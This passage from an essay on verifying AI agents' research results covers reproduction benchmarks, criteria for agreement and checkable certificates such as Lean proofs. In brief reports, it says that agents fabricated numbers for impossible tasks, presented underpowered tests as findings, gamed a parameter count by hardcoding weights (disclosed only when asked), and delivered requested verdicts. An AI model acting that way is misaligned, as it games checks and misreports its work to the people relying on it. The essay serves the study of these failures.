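These agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the reasons for their errors are still instructive. When agents gave a sound paper the lowest score, the cause was usually a trivial mistake. Most often, a data file was in a different folder from the one the code expected, and the agent reported the data as missing. In other cases, the error messages went to a log file that the agent never opened, or the agent wrote a faulty script for comparing the numbers. Newer results on running supplied code suggest that agents now largely avoid such false failures.

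When agents gave an unsound paper the highest score, the cause was more often careless checking, which better skill at installing packages won't fix. They had both inspected the code and compared the output with the paper in only 42% of these cases. Some read whole files at once and overlooked the faulty lines.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) presents a newer benchmark, ReplicatorBench, which uses studies that someone has tried to replicate with new data. The agent has to find the relevant information, register an analysis plan, carry it out, and interpret the result against the original claim. Some of the studies did not replicate, so the benchmark can measure how often an agent wrongly confirms a claim, which most of the other benchmarks can't.

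People make both kinds of error too. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, look for coding errors and propose further checks.

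| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The organisers had reproduced all the selected results beforehand, so every failure in the first row was a false failure. This gives the AI-led teams a false-failure rate of 63%. That figure is out of date because the events took place in 2024 and people were copying material into a chat program. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led teams' performance a lower bound.

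The result in the last row may be less outdated than the others. AI-assisted teams reproduced the numbers about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. Over-reliance on ChatGPT is a plausible explanation, though the experiment didn't establish the cause. The AI-led teams didn't report significantly more false errors than the other teams. Their main weakness was overlooking real errors, which made them prone to confirming flawed results.

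People were not a reliable standard either. On average, the 103 teams missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. The share missed was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams. So even a careful human check that finds nothing wrong is only modest evidence that an analysis is sound, at least if the reviewers have just a day.

### Putting the agents' complaints to the authors

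Benchmarks rarely show whether an agent's complaint about a paper is justified, because nobody asks the paper's authors. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) asked them in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. Agents checked the code behind 133 figures and tables in 36 papers accepted by the conference STAI-X 2026. For each figure or table, the papers' authors had filled in a checklist that gave the command to run, the expected running time, and anything outsiders couldn't reproduce, for example because the data were private.

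In 85 of the 133 checks, the agent failed to produce new output, but it judged that 68 of these failures required nothing from the authors. Often the full experiment needed more time or computing power than the audit allowed. The other 17 called for a correction or an explanation, as did three checks in which the code ran but the output was incomplete or didn't match. If the conference had treated every failed run as a sign of a faulty paper, it would have faulted 85 papers, most without good grounds, and missed three with real problems.

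After people reviewed the complaints, the conference sent 20 requests to the teams behind ten papers. All ten teams updated their code, which suggests that most of the requests had some basis. But the teams had a strong incentive to cooperate, because the conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved request. Fourteen of the requests concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The audit therefore mainly found incomplete packages, and a paper's results may be correct even if its package is incomplete.

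A human reviewer also caught a clear false alarm when an agent, in its second round, still reported that the code for one calculation was missing. The reviewer found the code elsewhere in the same submission. In another case, the agent would have kept open a request about a figure of running times, but the reviewer accepted that the authors had measured the times themselves and that nobody needed to repeat every measurement.

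The agents were not fully consistent across runs either. Dong and colleagues repeated the first round three times on the ten papers, which had a total of 39 figures and tables. The agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of these as needing action. When the researchers replaced the authors' checklists with blank ones, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27.

The checklists probably often prevent false alarms, but they can also hide errors. One checklist contained instructions to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents with this checklist did so and looked no further. One of the agents with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the program that had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The authors' guidance can make false failures rarer and false confirmations more common, much as the published paper did in Alizadeh and colleagues' test.

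A much larger exercise produced more disputed results. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents on papers from ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The aim was to reproduce the major claims of every paper, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

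Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In many of these cases, at least one team must have been wrong, unless the teams had tested different versions of a claim. Some of the falsifications were important and correct, including one that found a flaw in a theorem about robustness, and several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. Others turned out to be wrong on review. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units. An agent's report that it has falsified a claim is therefore worth following up, but someone should check it for such errors before contacting the paper's authors.

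### From known results to new ones

All of these tests start from a finished paper. Someone has already chosen the question, the data and the method, and the agent usually has a number to aim for. An agent that verifies another agent's new finding may have none of this.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions whose answers it couldn't look up. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

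The agent did all the engineering without help, which fits the high scores on running code, but it struggled to decide what would count as an answer. It proposed hypotheses much like the original authors', then rejected them after tests on small datasets that it had put together by hand or generated artificially. It presented these negative results as findings, even though the tests were underpowered, meaning they had little chance of detecting a real effect. If an agent did this while verifying the tutoring claim, it might analyse thirty pupils, find nothing significant and report that tutoring doesn't work. Skill with software wouldn't prevent this kind of false failure.

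The agent also had AI reviewers assess its drafts. In dozens of rounds, they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the same findings. It stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all of the same problems appeared.

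There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves spent months on their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the reviewers, but a larger and newer test supports the same conclusion. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, each covering the whole process from reading the literature to writing a manuscript. The researchers tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with 168 runs per configuration. The best configuration passed 46 runs, or 27%. A manual review attributed the failures mainly to loose reasoning and weak intuition, and less to gaps in physics knowledge or errors in execution.

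New claims also differ from benchmark tasks in that most of those tasks were chosen because their answers are correct. Alizadeh and colleagues discarded results that didn't come out identical three times, and Ye and colleagues chose papers known to be highly reproducible. This is reasonable for testing an agent's skill, because a correct answer makes grading simple. But such tasks can measure only s, the share of correct results that the agent confirms, and provide almost no information about f.

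Suppose an agent confirms 93% of correct results, and a reader gives a new claim a probability of 0.30 before the check. The agent then confirms the claim. The reader's new probability depends on a number that the benchmark doesn't provide:

| Share of incorrect results that the agent confirms (f) | Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | Probability that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 0.95 |
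| 10% | 9.3 | 0.80 |
| 37% | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 93% | 1 | 0.30 |

All four agents would get the same score on a benchmark of correct results. The 37% figure is how often Claude Code supplied numbers for impossible tasks when it had the paper, so the third row is plausible.

Practice on known results may even make f worse. An agent that can see the published number can keep debugging until it gets that number, then stop. This is an efficient way for the agent to find its own mistakes if the number is right, but if the number is wrong, the same habit leads the agent to look for a reason to agree with it.

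A laboratory can measure f by planting errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include several versions of the same task, some with deliberate mistakes in the code or data. For the tutoring agent, the laboratory could collect analyses it has already checked thoroughly and introduce errors into some of them. It might swap the booked hours for the attended hours in one, delete the dropouts in another, and change the reported 0.42 to 0.52 in a third. It would then mix these with the unaltered analyses and give them all to the verifying agent.

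Thirty damaged analyses would be enough for a rough estimate of f. If the agent confirmed none of them, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that f is below 10%, provided the thirty were reasonably independent. With s at 93%, a confirmation would then have a likelihood ratio of at least about 9. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of errors the laboratory had thought to plant.

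## What counts as agreement and what a failed rerun shows

A verifying agent confirms the tutoring finding if its result agrees with the first agent's, but two results can agree in one respect and differ in another. Suppose the laboratory has three runs on the same table of pupils:

| Run | What the agent did | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deleted the dropouts | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 | Supported |
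| B | Kept the dropouts | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | Supported |
| C | Deleted the dropouts and allowed for similarity between pupils at the same school | 0.42 | −0.01 to 0.85 | Inconclusive |

Run B reaches the same verdict as run A with a much smaller effect. Run C finds the same effect as run A but has a wider margin of error, so its verdict is different. Whether either of them confirms run A depends on the criterion:

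| Criterion | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | No | No |
| Estimates within 0.05 of each other | No | Yes |
| Estimates within 0.20 of each other | Yes | Yes |
| Same sign | Yes | Yes |
| Both significant at the 5% level (interval excludes zero) | Yes | No |
| Overlapping intervals | Yes, barely | Yes |
| Same verbal conclusion | Yes | No |

### Choosing a criterion

Identical output is the right standard for a replay, because the same code should print the same digits, but it is too strict for a new run, which could fail just because it rounded differently.

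A tolerance is more forgiving, but someone has to choose the unit it is measured in. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild published analyses from descriptions of the methods, and scored the estimates in two ways. The first was a letter grade based on the percentage difference from the original, from A (under 2%) to E (60% or more, or the wrong sign). Run B's effect is just over 40% below run A's, which would earn a D. The second was whether the new estimate lay within 1.96 of the original's standard errors, a test that is easier to pass when the original is less precise. Run A has a standard error of 0.05, so run B is 3.4 standard errors away and fails. If run C, with a standard error of 0.22, had been the original, run B would have been only 0.8 standard errors away and would have passed.

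How agreement is measured can also affect whether an agent looks stable. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade across the runs. But when they compared individual coefficients between runs, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a poor way to test whether reruns agree. If runs A and B had used different pupils, the gap of 0.17 would have been 2.4 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance even though the intervals overlap. But the runs used the same pupils, so the gap comes from what the agents did with the table, not from who was in the sample.

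A shared verdict is the easiest criterion to meet, partly because there are so few possible verdicts. Matching the sign of an effect is also easy, for a similar reason. In Kohler and colleagues' data, always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

It therefore makes sense to choose the criterion based on what someone will do with the result, and before seeing the second answer. If a school district will pay for tutoring only if the effect is at least 0.30, runs A and B disagree about whether the effect is large enough, even though they reached the same verdict. They agree if the district only wants to know whether tutoring helps at all.

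### One set of reanalyses, two scores

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two criteria for agreement can differ. The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science, with a short claim from each but without the original code. The agent analysed each study five times. The researchers converted its estimates to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, as the 0.42 does. For each study, they averaged the five estimates and took the majority of the five verdicts. The agent produced a usable estimate for 169 studies, 82 of which human analysts had already reanalysed.

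| | Within 0.05 of the published effect | Same conclusion as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, all 169 studies | 24% | 80% |
| Agent, the 82 studies with human reanalyses | 40% | 95% |
| Human analysts, the same 82 studies | 28% | 83% |

An earlier version of the paper, based on 76 studies, reported 41% and 96% for the agent and 34% and 74% for people. Those human figures come from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* and count each reanalysis separately, whereas the newer ones appear to be calculated per study. Widening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the 34% to 57%. Only 2% of the human reanalyses reached the opposite conclusion, and 24% found no effect or were inconclusive.

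The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because each claim was a finding the original paper had reported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The agent could also read the paper. The researchers told it not to copy any statistics, and they found no sign of copying when they inspected its reasoning. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, made little difference. But an abstract usually states the main finding, so the agent could probably learn the direction of the effect from the abstract alone.

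The figures also don't show that the agent was a better analyst than the people. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects and only 0.11 with the people's estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the people were free to pursue their own defensible analyses, whereas the agent's set-up may have kept it closer to the original path. Staying close helps to recover the published number, but the people who strayed provided more information about whether the claim survives a different analysis.

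### Reproduced claims that are not robust

A result can reproduce perfectly and still depend on a single decision, as run A's 0.42 depends on deleting the dropouts. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) measured reproduction and robustness separately for 324 papers. Each paper uses one of 13 natural experiments, which are events that affect some firms or stocks and not others. In one, the US securities regulator ran a trial that changed the short-selling rules for some stocks.

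Agents first tried to reproduce each paper's main estimate. An agent's estimate counted as a reproduction if it had the same sign as the published one, had a p-value of at most 0.10, and differed from the published one by at most 25% (or, in linear models, by at most 0.10 standard deviations of the outcome).

Agents then combined the defensible analytical choices, much as in Gao and Xiao's earlier test on ten papers. The median paper had 26 choices, and the agents varied only the four to eight that they considered most consequential. Each combination is a specification, and the median paper had 192 of them. The agents fixed the list before estimating any alternative. Gao and Xiao then computed the share of specifications that keep the paper's claim:

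S = (1/N) Σ_c 1{sign(b_c) = sign(β̂)} · 1{p_c < 0.10}

Here b_c and p_c are the estimate and p-value in specification c, β̂ is the published estimate, N is the number of specifications, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Claims that report an effect in a given direction | Number | Average share of specifications that keep the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 128 | 41% |
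| Not reproduced | 176 | 14% |
| All | 304 | 25% |

Reproduction is therefore a useful sign of robustness but a weak guarantee, because the average reproduced claim failed in more than half of its specifications. The criterion matters here too. The estimates kept the published sign in 68% of specifications on average, and those that failed mostly lost statistical significance rather than changed sign.

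Claims also held up less often as the reanalysis moved further from the original. Among reproduced claims, the claim held in 81% of cases under the paper's own specification. This was below 100% mainly because Gao and Xiao often calculated p-values differently from the original paper. The share fell to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. Authors conventionally test robustness by changing one choice at a time, which will tend to overstate it.

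In 16% of the papers, one choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. One paper studied a state law that took effect on different dates in different states. Researchers accept several statistical methods for such data, and the claim held in 100% of the specifications that used one of them, 81% of those that used a second and 2% of those that used a third.

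A low share doesn't show that a claim is false. Some defensible options add noise, which can make a true effect statistically insignificant. The gap between 41% and 14% also partly reflects how well the agents could reconstruct the data. They found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers. For the rest, they rebuilt the data from current databases, which may differ from the ones the authors used. They reproduced 15 of 18 claims when they had the authors' data or code, compared with 39% when they didn't.

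It is also hard to say what share of specifications is too low to support a claim. If there were no effect and nobody had picked the claim for its results, about 5% of specifications would support it by chance. But published claims have usually been picked that way, often on much the same data, so more than 5% would probably support a false one, and nobody knows how many more.

For the tutoring finding, a high share would show that most defensible analyses find a benefit, but not that 0.42 is a typical estimate. If every specification gave a significant effect between 0.15 and 0.42, the share would be 100% even though the reported figure was the largest. The m-value of Miao and colleagues detects this problem because it shows where a reported result falls among the results that someone could have reported.

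### The experimenters' regress

When a second agent fails to get the first agent's result, the result may be wrong, or the second agent may have failed to test it properly. The sociologist Harry Collins explained in *Changing Order* (1985) why it can be hard to tell which. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. That counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. To know whether a detector worked, the physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, and they disagreed about that. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

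Two readers can respond to the same failure in opposite ways without either of them reasoning badly. Suppose a competent agent reproduces every sound result and no unsound one, while an incompetent agent always fails. If q is the probability that the result is sound and r the probability that the agent is competent, then after a failure

Pr(sound | failure) = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

Pr(competent | failure) = r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

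| Reader | Probability that the result is sound, before and after | Probability that the agent is competent, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, untested agent | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.19 |
| Sceptic, untested agent | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
| Believer, well-tested agent | 0.90 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.83 |

Two people who start with the same opinion of an agent can draw different conclusions from the same failed rerun. Someone who already believed the result concludes that the agent is probably no good, while someone who doubted it concludes that the result is almost certainly wrong.

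The last row shows that even the believer has to give up the claim if the agent has been calibrated, meaning that it has already done well on results whose status is known. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, made this argument in reply to Collins. Weber's critics had fed pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that his method was better at finding real signals. For Collins, that exchange showed the weakness of calibration, which assumes that the known cases resemble the unknown one. Likewise, an agent that does well on published economics papers with tidy data may do badly on a laboratory's own half-documented table.

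Besides arguing about calibration, the critics found mistakes that anyone could recognise without first deciding whether the waves existed. For example, Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors, but the records he had matched were about four hours apart. An agent's work can be checked in a similar way. Before the agent doing the rerun estimates the effect of tutoring, it should be able to match the first run's number of pupils and their average earlier score, neither of which depends on whether tutoring works. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao compared the number of observations for the unreproduced claims where they could, and it was off by more than 1% for 87% of them. We can't conclude much about the claims from those failures until someone has explained the missing or extra observations.

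Opponents can also agree in advance on what would settle the matter. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. They designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced most of the conflict to differences in their instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had just announced it. Neither researcher had been incompetent, and the simple model above leaves out the possibility that competent experimenters get conflicting results.

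### Failures on results that people had already reproduced

Kohler and colleagues avoided much of the regress by choosing 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the authors' code. If an agent failed on one of these, the published numbers were not the cause. The agents worked from the original data and a description of the method, without seeing the results, the paper or the code. The best of them recovered most of the results.

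For the tables that the agents reproduced poorly, another agent compared the new code with the original code and traced each difference to its source. The most common cause was that the paper had omitted or misdescribed something the code did. Errors by the agents were the second most common. Other differences came from missing data or a faulty description given to the agents.

One paper, for example, didn't say which number stood for Democrats in its data. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, which was right. Both had the same incomplete description, but only the wrong guess produced a discrepancy that the researchers could count against the paper. A successful rerun can therefore hide the same gap in the description that a failed one exposes. (An incomplete description doesn't make the paper's finding wrong, either.)

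Kohler and colleagues had people check 53 of the differences. The checkers confirmed that 49 were real and meaningful, but they confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those 49. When two people judged the same 27 cases, they always agreed that there was a meaningful difference, but their assessments of its source matched only 48% of the time, often because one of them was unsure. The result also depended on which model assigned the sources. Replacing the GPT-5.4 agent with one based on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share attributed to the agents from 33% to 45%. The ranking of causes is therefore tentative. It is much easier to establish what differs between two analyses than what caused the difference, which is a good reason to begin a diagnosis with the difference.

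### Finding the choice that made the difference

Suppose runs A and B come from two different agents, and the laboratory wants to know why one found 0.42 and the other 0.25. It should first rule out simple errors. Kohler and colleagues informally checked the estimates that were furthest off and found that most had unit problems, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. In nine of Holtdirk and colleagues' runs, the agent entered one kind of test statistic in the field meant for another, which turned an ordinary result into an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The laboratory should also run each agent a few more times. If the first agent's results range from 0.20 to 0.45, the two agents may not consistently disagree.

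It then replays both scripts. If run A's script doesn't produce 0.42, the problem is in run A's report, and there is no need to look for a difference in method.

If both scripts reproduce their reported numbers, the laboratory compares the traces. Comparing the table of pupils after each stage is easier than matching the traces line by line, which is rarely useful because two agents will name things differently and work in a different order. For example, both runs might begin with 900 pupils, but after cleaning, run A has 760 left while run B still has 900. The laboratory would then look first at the command that removed the 140 pupils.

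The first difference isn't always the one that matters. Run B might have corrected the spelling of a school's name earlier on, with no effect on the result. A difference is consequential if changing it, and nothing else, moves the result by more than the tolerance that the laboratory has chosen. So the laboratory takes run A's script, puts the dropouts back, leaves every other line alone and runs it again. It also makes the opposite change to run B's script. Suppose the runs also differed in whether they adjusted for earlier scores:

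| | No adjustment for earlier scores | Adjustment for earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dropouts deleted | 0.42 (run A) | 0.38 |
| Dropouts kept | 0.28 | 0.25 (run B) |

Restoring the dropouts lowers the effect by 0.14 in run A's script, and deleting them raises it by 0.13 in run B's. The adjustment accounts for only 0.03 or 0.04, so most of the disagreement comes from how the runs handled dropouts. If changing how dropouts were handled had mattered a lot in one script and hardly at all in the other, the two choices would interact, and the laboratory would have to report all four numbers instead of naming one cause.

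None of this establishes which option is right. Someone who hasn't seen the numbers should decide that based on the research question. If the question is how tutoring affects every pupil who starts it, then simply deleting the dropouts is a mistake, and the failed rerun has refuted the 0.42. If the laboratory never specified which pupils the question was about, the two runs have answered different questions. The laboratory then has to specify which one it meant, or report both effects and label each.

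To test whether the missing instruction caused the disagreement, researchers can add an instruction to keep the dropouts to the specification and give the task to fresh copies of both agents. If their estimates are now close, the missing instruction was probably the cause. If one agent still deletes the dropouts, that agent is at fault.

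## Claims that can be checked without running the agent again

When two runs disagree about tutoring, someone has to find the choice that made them differ and decide which option was right. People can check other results directly. If an agent reports that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two factors. The check works whether the agent reasoned or guessed, and whether or not its next ten runs would find the factors again.

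The pair of factors is a certificate, which people can check without knowing how anyone found it. The factors are equally good evidence even if the agent tried forty wrong pairs first, unlike a regression picked as the best of forty. Habits that all the agent's runs share don't weaken this evidence either. The share f of incorrect results that pass now depends on the checker, and it is practically zero when the check is multiplication.

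### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check that every step follows from the axioms. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computing since the late 2000s.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

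f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree.

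A quantum computer that reads its input T times answers yes with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, until the polynomial is nearly constant. By the theorem, this takes few reads on most inputs. So for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

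PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. It later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version. A second run might have taken a month or found nothing, but that would not affect whether the theorem is true.

Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through it and understood it. He had blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempt that turned out to be fallacious. Lean rules out faulty steps, while the experts can judge whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted and explain why it holds.

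Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed about Lean proofs. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem that it proves really the one it is supposed to prove? And does the proof go through only because of a kernel bug?

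Computers can do most of the checking for the last three. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running every file through the kernel again. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors. A bug in the first kernel would affect every check that used it, so a second kernel helps catch such bugs, much as a second model helps catch the first model's errors in an analysis.

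Someone has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the claim. It helps if other people wrote the statement beforehand, because a prover who writes both the statement and the proof could, by mistake, prove something easier. For example, the Lean community confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

A smaller mismatch arose with matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians had sought the exponent ω since the 1960s. In November 2026 OpenAI posted a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036* that the paper's theorem covers procedures that may use division, but the Lean version covers only procedures that never divide. The gap may be easy to close, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove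 divisions from computations of this kind, but anyone who uses his argument is relying on more than the Lean certificate.

People can also misreport a theorem after Lean has checked it. Aaronson complains about a computer scientist who told his followers on X that the new proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem does not apply to Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum speedup, because that algorithm works on inputs with a repeating pattern, not random ones.

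### Objects that a program can test

A certificate can also be a constructed object. The agent in *Infinity Machine* searched for a quantum circuit that prepares 23 qubits in a particular error-protected state. The best published circuits used 44 two-qubit gates in 8 layers or 45 in 7 layers. In the first session, all four runs returned the circuit they had started from. In the second, one run found a circuit with 44 gates in 6 layers.

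A laboratory that judged this finding by rerunning the agent might well have rejected it. But the circuit is public, so anyone can simulate it. The simulation tracks 2²³ (about 8.4 million) numbers and gives exactly the required state.

The certificate proves only that such a circuit exists. The agent didn't find one with 43 gates in ten billion evaluations, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

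For another problem, the verifier tested every possible case. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. If a network sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s, it sorts any input. The agent looked for a network that sorts 31 items with fewer than the record 180 comparisons, and found one with 179 that failed on a single sequence out of 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. A million random tests would have had a 99.95% chance of missing that failure. The verifier, which tries every sequence in about 15 seconds, rejected the network.

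Such checks depend on the verifier testing the right thing. One task in *Infinity Machine* was to build the smallest language-model-like network that can add two ten-digit numbers. A run "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by writing four of the network's weights into its code as constants, which the parameter count didn't include. Under a stricter count, the network had five. The agents disclosed the loophole when someone asked them about risks.

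The sorting task had a less visible fault. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The system ran the verifier on cases with known answers, had a second agent try to fool it with 23 invalid solutions, and had a third agent write its own checker without seeing the verifier. None of these safeguards exposed the mistake, because they tested whether the verifier accepted valid networks, not whether it gave better ones higher scores. No run found a valid network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would not have reported it.

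A laboratory that uses a verifier should therefore test it as it would test a replicating agent, with planted errors and known successes. The tests should include pairs of solutions in which one is better than the other. Where possible, the laboratory should use a verifier that predates the claim. To check one of the Infinity Machine's records, on how much noise a quantum channel can tolerate, the machine's operator ran the previous record-holders' certification program, unchanged, on the new solution.

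### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some historical claims can be recomputed too. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help to secure much of the internet. Each equation contains a constant that comes from hashing a 160-bit number called the curve's seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked them to create a hidden weakness.

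*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts the most popular theory of the curves' origins. Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled hashing a joke such as "Bob and Jerry rule", but nobody could find a phrase that worked. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in less than 30 minutes.

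The seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, sets out the procedure:

1. Start the generator with the current time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Draw random bytes and take them in groups of 20, which is 160 bits.
3. Try each group as a seed, and reject it if the resulting curve is unsuitable.

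For P-256, one of the curves, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed is the 1,842nd group. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to carry out the procedure and recovered the seeds.

He did not need to see how Claude had reached the answer, because coincidence can't explain the match. If Claude had tried 10,000 groups for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, it would have generated about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers. The probability that a given 160-bit seed would be among them by chance is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, and it would still be only about 4 × 10⁻³¹ if Claude had tried a million other procedures first. With the tutoring data, by contrast, forty attempts are enough to make a lucky result likely.

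The recomputation shows where the numbers came from but not what the NSA intended. About half of the seeds that the procedure accepts are missing from the published standard, and Valsorda could find no good explanation for this. He therefore argues separately that even if the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it had about a billion (2³⁰) options. The one concrete method that critics had described for planting a weakness relied on about 2⁷⁰. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, concludes that Solinas acted in good faith. That is very probably right, but it depends on Valsorda's argument as well as on the match.

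### Trying to refute a claim that has no certificate

No program can verify the claim that tutoring raises scores, because its truth depends on pupils and not only on the data file. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that science differs from software in this respect. Each failed test rules out a wrong version of a program that an agent is writing, whereas each new model that an agent fits to a fixed dataset tends to add another plausible explanation.

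To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The reports use different units, but converted to the same one (the change in a depression score for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood) they look like this:

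| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than the verdicts do. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first agent's estimate, which falls within the second interval. An effect of 0.045 is also negligible in practice on a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. The demonstration still shows how easily an agent can deliver the verdict someone asked for, though Bertran and colleagues' thousands of runs are much stronger evidence of that.

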